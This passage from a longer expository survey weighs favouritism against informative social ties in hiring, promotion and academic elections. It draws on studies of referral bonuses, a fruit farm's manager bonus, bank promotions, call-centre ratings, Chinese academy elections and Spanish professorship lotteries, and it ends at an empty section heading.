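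Equitable Growth's *In the United States, it's not what you know* reports that working for a parent's employer raises a young person's initial earnings in a first job by 31%. This need not contradict the Swedish result, because a child can earn less than others who start at the same workplace and still earn more than they would have elsewhere.

Clearer evidence of a lower standard comes from the British colonial army in Ghana. Fafchamps and Moradi, cited by Beaman and Magruder, found that referrals lowered the quality of the army's recruits, and they attribute this to opportunism by the people who made the referrals.

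### Paying staff to recommend people

Firms that want more referrals often pay for them. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?*, tested a referral programme in randomly chosen stores of an Eastern European supermarket chain. According to an earlier draft, the trial lasted 13 months and covered 238 stores with more than 10,000 workers. In one group of stores, managers only told staff that referrals were welcome. In three other groups, they also offered bonuses of €50, €90 and €120 respectively. Employees got €15 when the firm hired the person they had referred, and the rest if both stayed for five months. The largest bonus was worth about 40% of a cashier's monthly take-home pay.

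Simply asking employees for referrals had no effect on how many made them. Bonuses did, but even with the largest one only 5% of new hires came through a referral. The firm cared most about staff turnover, which was about 80% a year in its stores, and referred workers were 40% less likely to leave than similar workers who had not been referred. This advantage shrank as the bonus grew, presumably because larger payments drew in worse referrals that employees would not otherwise have thought worth making. Employees had apparently been applying their own standard when deciding whom to refer, and they lowered it when the bonus was larger.

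Overall, the programme cut staff turnover by 15% and labour costs by up to 2.7%. Only about 5% of the savings came from referred workers staying longer than others. The rest came from workers who were not involved in any referral, and turnover fell even in stores where nobody made one. Friebel and colleagues say the best-supported explanation is that workers value being involved in hiring. A firm can therefore profit from a referral programme even if its staff are poor judges of their friends, so the popularity of such programmes is weak evidence that referrals are informative.

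Referrals were probably few because the jobs were unattractive. When the chain later extended the programme to its truck drivers and food-production workers, referrals made up almost three times as large a share of hires as they had among store staff. In surveys, workers, managers and members of the public all regarded the supermarket jobs as unattractive and the others as much better. Employees may not want to refer friends for work as cashiers. As on oDesk, this limits what the trial can show about favouritism, because people have little reason to favour their friends for jobs those friends don't want.

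Referrals also affected who got hired. At the supermarket chain, where most workers were women, referred workers were 10 percentage points more likely to be female than other recruits. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, found the opposite imbalance in an experiment during a recruitment drive in Malawi, where men recommended few women. But men could find qualified women when the researchers asked specifically for them, so they had not left women out simply because they knew no good ones.

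## Managers and the workers they are close to

The able men in Kolkata could tell which of their friends were good at puzzles, but they used this knowledge only when their own pay depended on the friend's score. Managers often face the same temptation to favour friends, because they decide who gets help, good ratings and promotion, and their choice may not affect their own pay. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, studied what happened on a British fruit farm when favouring friends began to cost managers money.

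### Ties and pay on a fruit farm

The farm hired university students from eight Eastern European countries for a few months, some as pickers and some as managers, and housed them all on site. It paid pickers by the kilogram. Each manager assigned rows to about 20 pickers, moved them to new rows when they finished, and replaced their full crates. In a 2006 draft of the study, Bandiera and colleagues calculate that a picker who waits five minutes in every hour for a crate loses about 8% of their output. Some rows also had more fruit than others. A manager could therefore raise a friend's earnings by giving them a better row or replacing their crates first.

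The researchers counted a picker and a manager as connected if they had the same nationality, had arrived at about the same time, or lived within five caravans of each other. They used these measures instead of actual friendships because managers may befriend people who already pick well. Pickers could not choose their caravans. Some connected pairs must have barely known each other, so the study probably understates the effect of real friendship.

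Each day, a senior employee sent pickers and managers to whichever fields had ripe fruit, so the same picker might work under a connected manager on Monday and an unconnected one on Tuesday. Bandiera and colleagues could therefore compare pickers with themselves on different days, which rules out the explanation that managers' friends were better pickers. Their records covered 393 pickers and 10 managers over 94 days in the summer of 2003. They showed which managers were on a field but not which pickers each one supervised, so the researchers measured a picker's connection by the share of the field's managers with whom the picker had a tie.

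For the first half of the season, managers earned a fixed wage. From 27 June they could also earn a bonus if the pickers on their field averaged more than a set number of kilograms an hour. The bonus grew as the average rose, but managers got none if the quality of the picking slipped. It added 7% to managers' hourly earnings on average, and 25% on the fields where they earned it. Pickers were paid in the same way as before, and the managers did not know they were part of an experiment.

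While managers were on fixed wages, pickers produced 9.5% more when they had a tie to every manager on the field than when they had a tie to none. Having a tie to at least one manager raised output by 4%. The effect was smaller because that manager was often in charge of other pickers. Once the bonus began, ties made no difference to output.

The friends' gains came partly from other pickers' losses, because a manager who gets to one picker sooner keeps another waiting. Under fixed wages, a tie to a manager raised a picker's output by 13% when a quarter of the pickers on the field had one. The gain fell to 8% when half had one and 4% when three-quarters did, and it disappeared when everyone did.

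The published article also compares pickers of different ability. When managers were paid fixed wages, they favoured the pickers they were connected to, regardless of ability. Under the bonus, they concentrated on able pickers, connected or not. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, low-ability pickers with a tie to their manager produced less under the bonus than under fixed wages, while high-ability pickers produced more, especially those without a tie.

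### What favouritism cost the farm

The amount of fruit depended on what the farm had planted years earlier, and pickers stayed on a field until they had cleared it. Favouritism therefore slowed the picking without reducing the harvest, so the relevant measure is kilograms picked per hour. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, more ties between managers and pickers lowered the farm's average productivity while managers were on fixed wages, but had no effect once managers were on the bonus. Under fixed wages, favouritism therefore reduced other pickers' productivity by more than it raised that of the managers' friends.

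Productivity rose by 21% after the bonus began, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of a companion paper on the same experiment. The rise cannot all be attributed to reduced favouritism, because managers on the bonus also gave the least able pickers less work and fired them more readily. Earnings also became more unequal. Slow pickers who had relied on a friend lost that protection, and those without friends gained little from the fairer system.

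The Innovation Growth Lab concludes that a firm in this position should encourage ties between managers and workers and pay managers for results. The evidence does not support encouraging ties, because they did not raise the farm's average productivity under the bonus.

### Why the bonus points to bias

If managers had helped their friends because they knew them to be good pickers, the bonus should have given them more reason to do so. In their 2006 draft, Bandiera and colleagues set this out in a model with one manager and two pickers. What the manager gains by directing effort towards picker *i* is

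(*b*/2 + σᵢ) × *k*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ.

Here *b* is the bonus for each extra kilogram of average output, divided by two because there are two pickers. σᵢ is how much the manager cares about that picker's earnings, and is zero for a stranger. *k*ᵢ is how much the manager's help achieves, which may be greater for a friend if friends communicate better. *e*ᵢ is how hard the picker works, and more able pickers work harder.

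Suppose first that managers care only about the bonus, so σ is zero for everyone. The manager then compares *k* × *e* for the two pickers, and the size of the bonus cancels out. If friends are worth helping because they are able or easy to work with, this is true under any bonus, small or large, but with no bonus the manager has no reason to prefer anyone.

Now suppose that the manager is fond of one picker, that the other is a stranger who works 1.5 times as hard, and that help achieves the same for both. Without a bonus, the manager helps the friend, even if the fondness is slight. With a bonus, the manager helps the friend only if *b*/2 + σ is greater than 1.5 × *b*/2, that is, if σ is more than a quarter of *b*. A large enough bonus therefore leads the manager to help the stranger, as happened on the farm. The manager is still fond of the friend, so we would expect the favouritism to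 return if the farm withdrew the bonus.

The same comparison helps with some other explanations:

| Why ties might matter | Effect of a tie under fixed wages | Effect of a tie under the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Managers want their friends to earn more | Friends pick more | Smaller, or none |
| Managers' help achieves more with friends | None, if managers care only about pay | Friends pick more |
| Pickers work harder to earn a friend a bonus | None | Friends pick more |
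| Friends chat instead of working | Friends pick less | Friends pick less |
| What happened | Friends picked 9.5% more | None |

Only the first explanation fits. It doesn't require affection, because a manager who took a cut of a friend's earnings would behave the same way.

The weakest part of the design is that all ten managers changed to the bonus on the same day, which left no group on fixed wages for comparison. Favouritism might have faded by midsummer anyway. To check, Bandiera and colleagues split each half of the season in two and found that the effect of ties did not change within either half but disappeared when the bonus began. They also tested meaningless "ties", such as having the same first initial as the manager or being born on the same day of the week, and these had no effect under either pay scheme.

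One possible defence of the managers is that the bonus changed what they knew as well as what they wanted. Managers on a fixed wage have little reason to find out which strangers pick fastest, but they learn about their friends by living alongside them. They might therefore help friends because those are the only workers they know to be good. The bonus makes it worthwhile to watch everyone, so able strangers start getting help too.

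The 2006 model cannot test this idea, because it assumes that managers already know how able everyone is. The published results by ability are more useful. They show that the managers favoured friends regardless of ability, and that the slow friends' output fell when the bonus was introduced. Managers who knew their friends' ability and acted on it would have helped only the able ones. If the managers knew nothing about anyone's ability, including their friends', they had no information advantage and were choosing on friendship alone.

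The timing also counts against this defence, though less strongly. Managers would have learned something about every picker over the weeks, even without trying. If ignorance about strangers was the problem, the friends' advantage should have shrunk before the bonus began, and it didn't. But managers may have started watching strangers more closely once it began, which could explain part of the able strangers' gains. A cleaner experiment would give some managers a daily list of each picker's output without a bonus. If those managers went on favouring their friends, lack of information could not be the reason.

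A modest bonus stopped managers' favouritism on the farm, but the farm could weigh what people picked, so managers could not earn the bonus by giving generous assessments. An employer that instead pays managers according to the ratings they give their teams rewards them for inflating those ratings.

The farm's records also show that favouritism can raise the output of favoured workers and so appear justified. Before any adjustment, pickers averaged 8.27 kilograms an hour under fixed wages when at least one manager on the field was connected to them, and 6.95 when none was. Someone using these figures to decide whom to rehire would have given managers' friends credit for the help they had received. For the same reason, an outcome test would have wrongly suggested that the friends deserved their advantage.

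### Breaks with the boss

Favouritism is harder to identify in promotions, where the employer is judging how well someone will do a different job. In *The Old Boys' Club*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2023) studied promotions at a large bank that rotated its managers between teams. A rotation gave employees a new manager for reasons largely unrelated to their performance. They could therefore follow similar employees whose new managers differed, such as men who moved from a female manager to a male one and men who moved from one female manager to another.

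Men who got a male manager were promoted faster over the following years than men who got a female manager. Women progressed at the same rate under male and female managers. Men's advantage under male managers could explain about a third of the gender gap in promotions at the bank.

The researchers also looked at how much time people spent with their managers, since sharing a gender does not in itself make two people close. Men took more of their breaks with their manager when the manager was a man, and the advantage in promotions appeared only among men who worked close to their manager. Similarly, male smokers who moved to a manager who also smoked spent more of their breaks with the manager and were more likely to be promoted.

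The men with male managers did not work harder or produce more than the others, so extra effort inspired by the new manager cannot explain why they rose faster. In this the bank differs from the fruit farm, where a tie to the manager did raise output.

Bias and better information could each have led to faster promotion without any difference in current output, so equal output does not show that the promotions were undeserved. A manager who spends every break with someone may learn whether that person is patient, discreet or good at handling conflict, which matters in a job supervising others. Few people are promoted at any one time, so the bar is high, which is when better information helps candidates most.

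An accuracy test could distinguish bias from better information by showing whether the extra contact helped only strong employees or weak ones too. Comparing the two groups' performance after promotion would also help, using measures that did not come from the same managers.

If women at the bank had as much informal contact with their managers as men do, the gap should narrow under either explanation. Taking promotion decisions away from the managers is riskier, because it would remove any favouritism but also discard whatever the managers had learned about their workers.

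### Ratings with a second measure of performance

Many firms rely on supervisors' ratings because they have no better measure of an employee's work, but call centres also record much of what their staff do. In *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) compared supervisors' ratings at one call-centre company with more objective measures. They found strong evidence that employees in smaller teams got better ratings than their measured performance justified. They also found some evidence that supervisors gave higher ratings to employees they had rated before.

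Breuer and colleagues expected supervisors to have closer ties with their staff in small teams. But supervisors of small teams also see more of each person's work, so their ratings might be better informed.

However, better information cannot easily explain ratings that are higher *on average*, because a supervisor has to rate everybody, not only those who pass some threshold. In the worked example, take one employee whose quality is 1 above average and another whose quality is 1 below. On average, a supervisor with the noisier signal would rate them 0.25 above and 0.25 below the mean, while one with the better signal would rate them 0.5 above and 0.5 below. The better signal raises the good employee's rating and lowers the poor one's by the same amount, so the average rating stays the same. If a whole group gets higher ratings than its performance warrants, the natural explanation is leniency.

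Small teams might still be better in ways that the company's measures missed. Their members may help each other more or be more patient with difficult callers, and a good supervisor would give them credit for it. Team size is also only a rough measure of friendship. A supervisor may be generous to a small team to avoid awkwardness with people they see all day, without feeling close to any of them. This leniency benefits everyone in the team, so it is unfair mainly when the company compares employees across teams for bonuses or promotions.

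The result for employees the supervisor had rated before is closer to a test of ties, but the evidence for it is weaker. These employees had stayed long enough for a second rating, and some of the poorer ones may have left. If the objective measures did not fully capture how much better the remaining employees were, the supervisors would look more biased than they were.

Supervisors may also stick to their earlier judgements. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted*, studied a company where managers normally saw employees' self-ratings before giving their own. When the self-ratings were unavailable, managers anchored on previous years' ratings, and the existing gaps by gender and race did not change. The study did not examine friendship, but a supervisor who once gave a friend a generous rating might similarly repeat it for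 years, even after the friendship had ended.

Call-centre data could also support an accuracy test, because the company measures the performance of every worker the supervisors rate. Comparing average ratings can show only whether supervisors are kinder to the workers they are close to, not whether they know them better.

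## Hometown ties in elections to the Chinese academies

Scientific academies judge whole careers, which are harder to measure than the weight of fruit picked or the length of a call, and their members may have known the candidates for decades. In *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science*, Fisman, Shi and colleagues (2018) studied elections to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering from 2001 to 2013. They examined whether nominees did better if they came from the same city as an influential member.

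Membership is the highest official honour for a Chinese scientist, and it pays well. Hunan province requires members' employers to provide a car, a driver and a salary of at least 200,000 yuan, more than twice what an ordinary full professor earns. According to Beijing Review (2014), the railway official Zhang Shuguang confessed in court to spending 23 million yuan ($3.7 million) on his campaign for the Academy of Sciences, partly on bribes and partly on paying scholars to prepare his materials. He had never published a peer-reviewed article, but in 2009 he reportedly came within one vote of election.

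### Two stages of voting

Every two years during the study period, the Academy of Sciences could elect up to 60 new members and the Academy of Engineering up to 90. Both academies have departments for fields such as chemistry or civil engineering, and each department votes on its own candidates. Existing members, known as fellows, could nominate candidates, and so could employers.

The first stage is by mail. Groups of at least 15 fellows with relevant expertise write assessments of the candidates, then everyone in the department reads them and votes yes or no on each candidate. About 40% of nominees got through. The second stage is a closed meeting, where three fellows review each remaining candidate and report to the department. The department votes once to draw up a shortlist slightly longer than the number of places, then votes again. The candidates with the most yes votes win, provided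 they reach a minimum share. At the Academy of Engineering, candidates in the second stage also give a presentation and answer questions.

A standing committee of 15 to 23 fellows runs the election in each department. It chooses the first-stage assessors and the three second-stage reviewers, who may include its own members. Committee members must attend the meeting, which is optional for other fellows. Committee members therefore have unusual opportunities to lobby for candidates and to tell colleagues what they know about them.

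Fisman and colleagues counted a nominee as connected if at least one member of the department's standing committee came from the same city. About 10% of the 4,921 nominations they analysed met this definition. In China, people from the same hometown, or *laoxiang*, often do each other favours, and many join hometown associations. But the data do not show whether a nominee and a committee member had ever met, so some connected pairs may have been strangers, as on the fruit farm.

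### An advantage that appears in the meeting

| | No hometown tie to the committee | Hometown tie to the committee | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominees who passed the first stage | 40.6% | 38.8% | About −1 point (not significant) |
| Candidates at the meeting who won election | 32.2% | 49.4% | About +16 points |
| Nominees who won election | 13.7% | 19.6% | About +5 points |

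The adjusted figures compare nominees in the same department and year, and control for publications, age, degrees, administrative rank and college ties. The extra 5 percentage points associated with a hometown tie make election 39% more likely than the base rate of 13.7%. Having a paper with at least 100 citations added only slightly more, at 6 points.

Ties to fellows outside the committee made no difference to a candidate's success, and neither did ties to the committees of other departments. This is evidence against the explanation that some cities produce many good scientists, who might supply both the committee members and the winning candidates. If that were the reason, a tie to any fellow in the department should predict success. When a city gained a committee member, its nominees' success rate also rose from 14.7% to 21.3%, and when it lost one, the rate fell from 18.3% to 12.8%.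 There were only 60 such changes, but a city's scientific talent is unlikely to change each time it gains or loses a committee member.

Fisman and colleagues think the advantage appears in the second stage because lobbying is easier face to face. However, a meeting is also the best place for people to share what they know that isn't in the file. Damaging information can emerge late too. In 2011 a committee member from Hunan nominated a transport official from the same province, who failed in the second stage after it came out that he had fabricated some of his research contributions and that other people had written some of his work.

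If committee members helped people from their hometown by supplying missing information, we might expect a smaller hometown advantage at the Academy of Engineering, where every voter at the meeting can question the candidates directly. The advantage was about 5 points at both academies, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference between them.

The size of the second-stage effect is stronger evidence of bias. When the bar is above average, better information can raise acquaintances' pass rate only to a limited extent. Suppose voters' information about strangers is as poor as in the worked example, with a γ of 1/4, and the bar is set so that 32% of strangers pass. Even if voters knew acquaintances' quality perfectly, only 41% of acquaintances would pass, because the rest would be below the bar. The estimated rate for connected candidates is about 48%. Better information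 alone could explain that rate only if voters knew almost nothing about unconnected candidates. This calculation assumes that quality is normally distributed and equal on average in the two groups. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, and an effect at the low end, about 7 percentage points, would be just small enough for better information to explain.

### The 2007 rule change and later reforms

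Before 2007, a hometown tie to the committee raised a nominee's chance of election by about 9 percentage points. From 2007 on, it had no effect on average. Success rates fell in 2007 for nominees with and without a tie, but much further for those with one, and by 2009 the two rates had converged.

The rules had recently become stricter. The science journalist Hepeng Jia reported that in 2006 the Chinese Academy of Sciences raised the share of yes votes a candidate needed from half to two thirds. It elected only 29 members in 2007, compared with 51 in 2005. The academies also began publishing their candidate lists in two national newspapers, rather than only in an internal bulletin and on a website. Fisman and colleagues suggest that influential fellows could no longer gather enough votes for their favourites. Zhang's defeat in 2009 fits this suggestion. If he was one vote short of two thirds,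 he would easily have met the old threshold, though other candidates might still have outranked him.

The change is hard to explain if the earlier advantage came only from better information. As the worked example showed, better information gives acquaintances a larger relative advantage when the bar is higher. A tougher contest should therefore have increased connected candidates' relative advantage, but their advantage disappeared.

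But under a two-thirds rule, a committee member with honest but private knowledge of a candidate may also fail to win enough votes, even after convincing half the committee. Because the lists appeared in national newspapers, a fellow might also hesitate to speak up for someone from the same town, even someone who deserved it. Several rules changed at about the same time, so the data cannot show which of them mattered.

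Later reforms dealt mainly with pressure from institutions. In 2014, according to Beijing Review, the academies stopped letting governments, universities and companies nominate candidates, leaving nominations to fellows and approved academic societies. Some institutions had been nominating unqualified people out of self-interest. Cui (2015), in *Think tank's membership rules amended*, reported that the Academy of Sciences had also excluded senior officials from nomination and threatened to dismiss fellows who took bribes. These reforms would have made Zhang's campaign harder. They do less to limit the influence of hometown ties, and may even make those ties more useful, because a candidate now depends more on knowing a fellow.

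The academies evidently still worry about lobbying. The national science association issued a notice prohibiting bribery and vote-buying in academy elections (Jiang, 2023), and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' rules for the 2025 election included trial measures to stop people from interceding for candidates. Each academy could elect up to 100 members that year, from 639 candidates for the Academy of Sciences and 660 for the Academy of Engineering (Xinhua, *China Announces Qualified Candidate List for 2025 Academician Selection*, 2025). They elected 73 and 71 (Xinhua, *China's leading academic institutions announce 144 new academicians*, 2025). In July 2026 the president of the Academy of Sciences, Hou Jianguo, called for further reform of the membership system (Ke, *China Science Daily*, 2026). The study's data end in 2013, so they can't show whether hometown ties have regained any influence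 since.

### Weaker records among connected fellows

Fisman and colleagues also compared the research records of connected and unconnected candidates, mainly by h-index, the largest number *h* such that a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Nominees had similar median h-indexes, 4 for the connected and 4.5 for the unconnected. Among those elected, the median was 4.5 for the connected and 10 for the unconnected. About 40% of unconnected fellows had a paper with at least 100 citations, compared with about 20% of connected fellows after adjusting for department, year and personal characteristics.

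By the logic of the outcome test, this result points to a lower bar, since the two groups started out alike. However, the test differs slightly from Becker's, because a bank cannot see whether a borrower will repay, while fellows could see most of a candidate's publication record before they voted. Fisman and colleagues counted citations up to 2014, so their measure includes some later recognition, but only for papers published by the end of the election year. They had good reason not to rely on later work, because membership itself changes a career. Election more than doubled a scientist's chance of becoming a dean or university president, and each additional fellow was associated with about 63 million yuan ($9.5 million) a year in extra government funding for the university.

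The distinction matters because someone who knows a candidate well needs the file less. Suppose, in the worked example, that the evaluator sees a file on everyone, with a noise variance of 3. For acquaintances, the evaluator also has private knowledge, which lowers the combined noise variance to 1. The evaluator applies the same bar of 0.5 to everyone.

| Accepted candidates | Average score in the file | Average true quality |
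|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.05 | 0.76 |
| Acquaintances | 1.83 | 0.92 |

The evaluator has no bias, and the accepted acquaintances are better despite having much weaker files. Pallais and Sands found a similar pattern when they simulated an employer who used both résumés and referrals. The weaker records of connected fellows are therefore not enough to prove that voters favoured them.

But an honest evaluator with private knowledge would still give the file some weight. In the example, accepted acquaintances score well above the average for all acquaintances (0). Connected fellows of the academies had h-indexes barely higher than those of connected nominees in general, and were less likely to have a paper with 100 citations (about 20%, against 26%). Among connected candidates who reached the meeting, those with weaker records tended to win. Even a lower standard for connected candidates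 doesn't explain this by itself, because a voter who wants to help people from home would normally still prefer the best of them.

Fisman and colleagues speculate that senior fellows may avoid promoting more capable people from their hometown, who could displace them in the local network. Alternatively, candidates with few citations may have survived the first stage because of other achievements, and committee members from their hometown may have known how important those achievements were. Voters would then have been using information that the h-index leaves out.

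Whatever the cause, hometown ties had a small effect on the overall quality of the membership, because few fellows had one. Fisman and colleagues calculate that barring fellows from judging candidates from their own hometown would raise the share of new fellows with a highly cited paper by 2.7 percentage points. They multiply the share of new fellows who had a tie (13.7%) by how much less likely those fellows were to have such a paper (19.8 points). The true effect may be smaller, because the places would go to people who had narrowly missed election, and they may have weaker records than the average unconnected fellow. However, the calculation leaves out every other kind of favouritism.

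### Would classmates and colleagues know more?

Fisman and colleagues give a separate reason why soft information is unlikely to explain the hometown advantage. People who attended the same college or work for the same employer should know more about each other's scientific ability than people from the same city. If committee members were using soft information, college and employer ties should help candidates at least as much as hometown ties, but the researchers found no robust effect of college or employer ties.

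The estimates are less clear-cut than this conclusion suggests. The table gives the effects on a nominee's chance of election when the analysis includes all three kinds of tie and compares people with the same employer.

| Shared background | Tie to a committee member | Tie to another fellow in the department | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hometown | +6.1 points | −1.1 points | 7.2 points |
| Employer | +2.8 points | −4.1 points | 6.9 points |
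| Undergraduate college | +1.3 points | +1.3 points | 0 points |

The estimate for an employer tie to the committee is positive but imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to a benefit of about 7 points, which is more than the estimated benefit of a hometown tie. Having a colleague in the department but off the committee seems to hurt, perhaps because departments avoid electing too many people from one institution. If so, a colleague on the committee may offset this disadvantage. In the last column, whether a colleague is on the committee appears to matter about as much as whether someone from the same hometown is, although the estimate for colleagues is also imprecise.

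The result for colleges fits the argument better, but people who attended the same college may not know much about each other. The average nominee was 58, and the data count two people as sharing a college even if they studied there at different times. A committee member learns little about a nominee's later research from having attended the same university in a different decade. Members of a hometown association may see more of each other than alumni do.

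An average effect near zero also does not rule out that committee members knew more about their former classmates, because better information helps strong candidates and hurts weak ones. Researchers would need to test whether committee members judged former classmates more accurately than other candidates.

In *Gender-specific favoritism in science*, Bao and Huang (2024) studied about a decade of the same academies' elections and reached a different conclusion. They found favouritism through hometown, college and employer ties, which can benefit men more than women. In a short summary of this work, *Gender Disparity in Science*, Bao and Huang (2023) report that about 11% of male candidates and 6% of female candidates won election. Coming from the same city or college as a committee member significantly improved men's chances but not women's.

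Analysing men and women separately can't account for much of the disagreement. If one nominee in ten were a woman, and college ties did nothing for women, the average effect would still be nine tenths of the effect for men. The samples probably differ too, since 14% of nominations succeeded in Fisman and colleagues' data, which is higher than either of Bao and Huang's figures. This is possibly because Fisman and colleagues left out 766 candidates whose birthplaces they could not find. Birthplaces were easier to find for winners, because the academies publish biographies of their fellows. The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to, since the earlier estimates for college and employer ties were mostly positive.

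If college and employer ties do help, the argument against soft information loses its main premise. Information still may not explain the advantage, because any kind of tie can also lead to favours. The difference between men and women is hard to explain by information if committee members can learn as much about female colleagues as about male ones, because able women should then also benefit from being better known. But men on the committee may spend more time with other men, as managers did at the bank that Cullen and Perez-Truglia studied, and so learn more about their male colleagues.

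Bao and Huang also found that women needed stronger academic records than men to win election, and they attribute most of this gap to favouritism towards connected men. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between connected and unconnected fellows. If voters knew more about the men, some men with modest records may have been elected for merits that their records did not show.

Bao and Huang recommend removing names and other identifying details from applications. This would be difficult at an academy, where most nominees are prominent and voters could recognise them from their work. If it succeeded, it would prevent favouritism but also stop voters from using any useful knowledge they had about the candidates. Barring fellows from judging people from their own hometown would exclude less of this knowledge, especially if Fisman and colleagues are right that voters learn little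 about scientific ability from hometown ties.

### What citations miss in engineering

The h-index is a particularly poor measure of engineers. In Fisman and colleagues' data, 36% of nominees to the Academy of Engineering had an h-index of zero, compared with 6% of nominees to the Academy of Sciences. Someone who has spent a career designing bridges or weapons may have published almost nothing in the international journals the index covers, and so have the same score as someone who has achieved very little.

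The Academy of Engineering openly values work of this kind. *Indigenization and inclusion in Chinese academia* (2025) includes translations of its 2023 election rules, which allow extra places for teams that have made outstanding contributions to major national projects. The rules also give national defence a separate channel with its own nominations, reviews and places. These rules are more recent than the elections in the study, but the academy has presumably always valued more than journal articles.

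Fisman and colleagues repeated their comparison with other measures and found that connected fellows also had fewer publications and total citations. But they did not have a clearly lower h-index in Chinese-language journals, where some engineers may be more likely to publish. The researchers doubt that these journals are a good guide to quality, and note that a high Chinese h-index did not help candidates win election.

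The Academy of Sciences provides a better test, because nearly all its nominees have some citations. The hometown advantage was just as large there, so it is not limited to a field where publications mean little. Comparing connected and unconnected fellows' records within that academy would show whether the gap in quality also appears there. For engineers, researchers could ask outside experts to rate all nominees' projects without telling them who had won or who had ties to the committee. If connected winners were still rated lower, engineering achievements that publications don't capture could not explain the gap.

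Even with better measures of quality, a lower bar for connected candidates and better information about them can offset each other in the averages. Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, propose a way to estimate both effects without measuring true quality. They look at how strongly the characteristics in a candidate's file predict success. If evaluators have extra knowledge of connected candidates, their decisions about those candidates look more random to an outsider who sees only the files, because some people with strong files lose and some with weak files win. Favouritism instead acts like a fixed bonus, so connected candidates can succeed with a weaker file than others need.

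To apply this method to the academies, researchers would need ties that are unrelated to candidates' hidden merits. Regular turnover on the standing committees comes fairly close. The method also requires that the file predict the result reasonably well for unconnected candidates. It did in the mail vote, where a paper with 100 citations raised a nominee's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. At the meeting, where the hometown advantage arose, a candidate's h-index barely predicted who won once other characteristics were taken into account.

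## Randomly drawn committees for Spanish professorships

From 2002 to 2006, anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor at a Spanish public university first had to pass a national contest in their discipline. Officials drew the judges by lot, whereas turnover on the Chinese academies' committees only roughly resembles a lottery. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) uses the Spanish draws to measure how much it helped candidates to have an acquaintance on the committee. A 2012 draft of the study covers 967 contests and 31,750 applications, of which about 11% succeeded.

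### How the draw worked

Candidates applied before anyone knew who would judge them. After applications closed, ministry officials drew seven committee members from a drum containing one ball for each eligible professor in the discipline. The committee assessed each candidate's résumé and a piece of their research, and candidates for associate professorships also gave a lecture. About ten people competed for each place. Universities created few posts, so passing the contest usually meant promotion.

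The law required professors to step aside if they had a very close personal connection with a candidate. The lottery assigned 832 professors to judge their own doctoral students, but only 22 resigned. The contests therefore show the effects of very close ties, which many other systems try to exclude.

Among candidates for full professorships, 18% of those with a supervisor or co-author on the committee succeeded, compared with 6% of those with no connection. Candidates who know many professors also tend to have better records, so this gap does not isolate the effect of the tie. Zinovyeva and Bagues therefore compared the number of ties each candidate had on the committee with the number expected before the draw.

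Suppose a candidate for a full professorship knows 10 of the 70 eligible professors. A committee of seven will include one of them on average, but about a third of draws will include none. Another candidate who knows 10 of the 70 has the same expected number, so only luck can give one of them more acquaintances on the committee than the other. The researchers estimated

*y* = β₀ + β₁(*c* − μ) + error,

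where *y* is 1 if the candidate passes and 0 otherwise, *c* is the actual number of ties and μ is the expected number. A candidate's talent may affect μ, but it can't affect the difference between *c* and μ. As expected, this difference was unrelated to candidates' publications, citations and age.

### What each tie was worth

A candidate has a strong tie to an evaluator who is their doctoral supervisor, co-author or colleague. For associate professorships, "colleague" means someone at the university where the candidate took their doctorate, because the data do not give the candidate's current employer. Weak ties come from doctoral examinations, for example when the evaluator examined the candidate's thesis or the two examined someone else's together.

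An extra supervisor or co-author on the committee raised a candidate's chance of promotion by 9 percentage points. The increase was 14 points for supervisors alone, 4 for a colleague and 2 for a weak tie. Indirect links, such as a shared co-author, had no effect. By comparison, a candidate one standard deviation above average on all four of publications, citations, students supervised and theses examined gained about 7 points.

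These effects are large, but their size does not prove bias. In the worked example from the first section, if the bar is raised until only 11% of strangers pass, about 20% of acquaintances pass, because the unbiased evaluator has better information about them. That 9-point difference is the same as the gain from having a supervisor or co-author on the committee.

### Publications after promotion

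To look for bias, Zinovyeva and Bagues compared the records of the 3,573 successful candidates. They combined publications, citations, theses supervised, theses examined and age into one score, weighting each by how much it seemed to count in promotion decisions. The table shows the difference in score associated with one extra tie on the committee, measured in standard deviations of the score among all candidates in a contest.

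| Tie | Before the contest | Next five years, all | Next five years, associate professors | Next five years, full professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor or co-author | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| Colleague | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Weak tie | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.25 | +0.01 |

Candidates promoted with a strong tie on the committee had weaker records than other successful candidates before and after the contest. Those promoted with a weak tie did better afterwards, especially new associate professors. None of the differences among full professors is statistically significant. Zinovyeva and Bagues conclude that bias outweighs any gain in information when a supervisor, co-author or colleague judges the candidate, whereas weaker ties may improve selection.

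The random draw makes this a better outcome test than most because it rules out initial differences between connected and unconnected candidates. The poorer records of the strongly connected winners therefore suggest that committees held them to a lower standard. The result for weak ties shows that evaluators with weak ties to candidates knew something useful about them, but not that they were impartial.

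The results also differed between supervisors and co-authors. Candidates promoted with their supervisor on the committee had much weaker records before the contest than other winners (−0.19), but afterwards the gap was smaller (−0.07) and no longer statistically significant. Those promoted with a co-author on the committee had similar records to other winners before the contest (−0.01) but did worse afterwards (−0.10). Supervisors may therefore have known about promising work that their students had not yet published, with no sign that co-authors had similar knowledge, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

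The clearest evidence that evaluators have useful private knowledge comes from professors who had examined the candidate's thesis. Candidates promoted with such an examiner on the committee had no better records at the time than other promoted candidates, but their records over the next five years were 0.13 standard deviations better. An examiner has read the candidate's work closely and questioned them about it, usually with no career stake in the result. The larger figure of 0.25 for new associate professors partly reflects rarer ties, such as having examined a thesis together, which only about 2% of those candidates had with a committee member.

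### What later publications leave out

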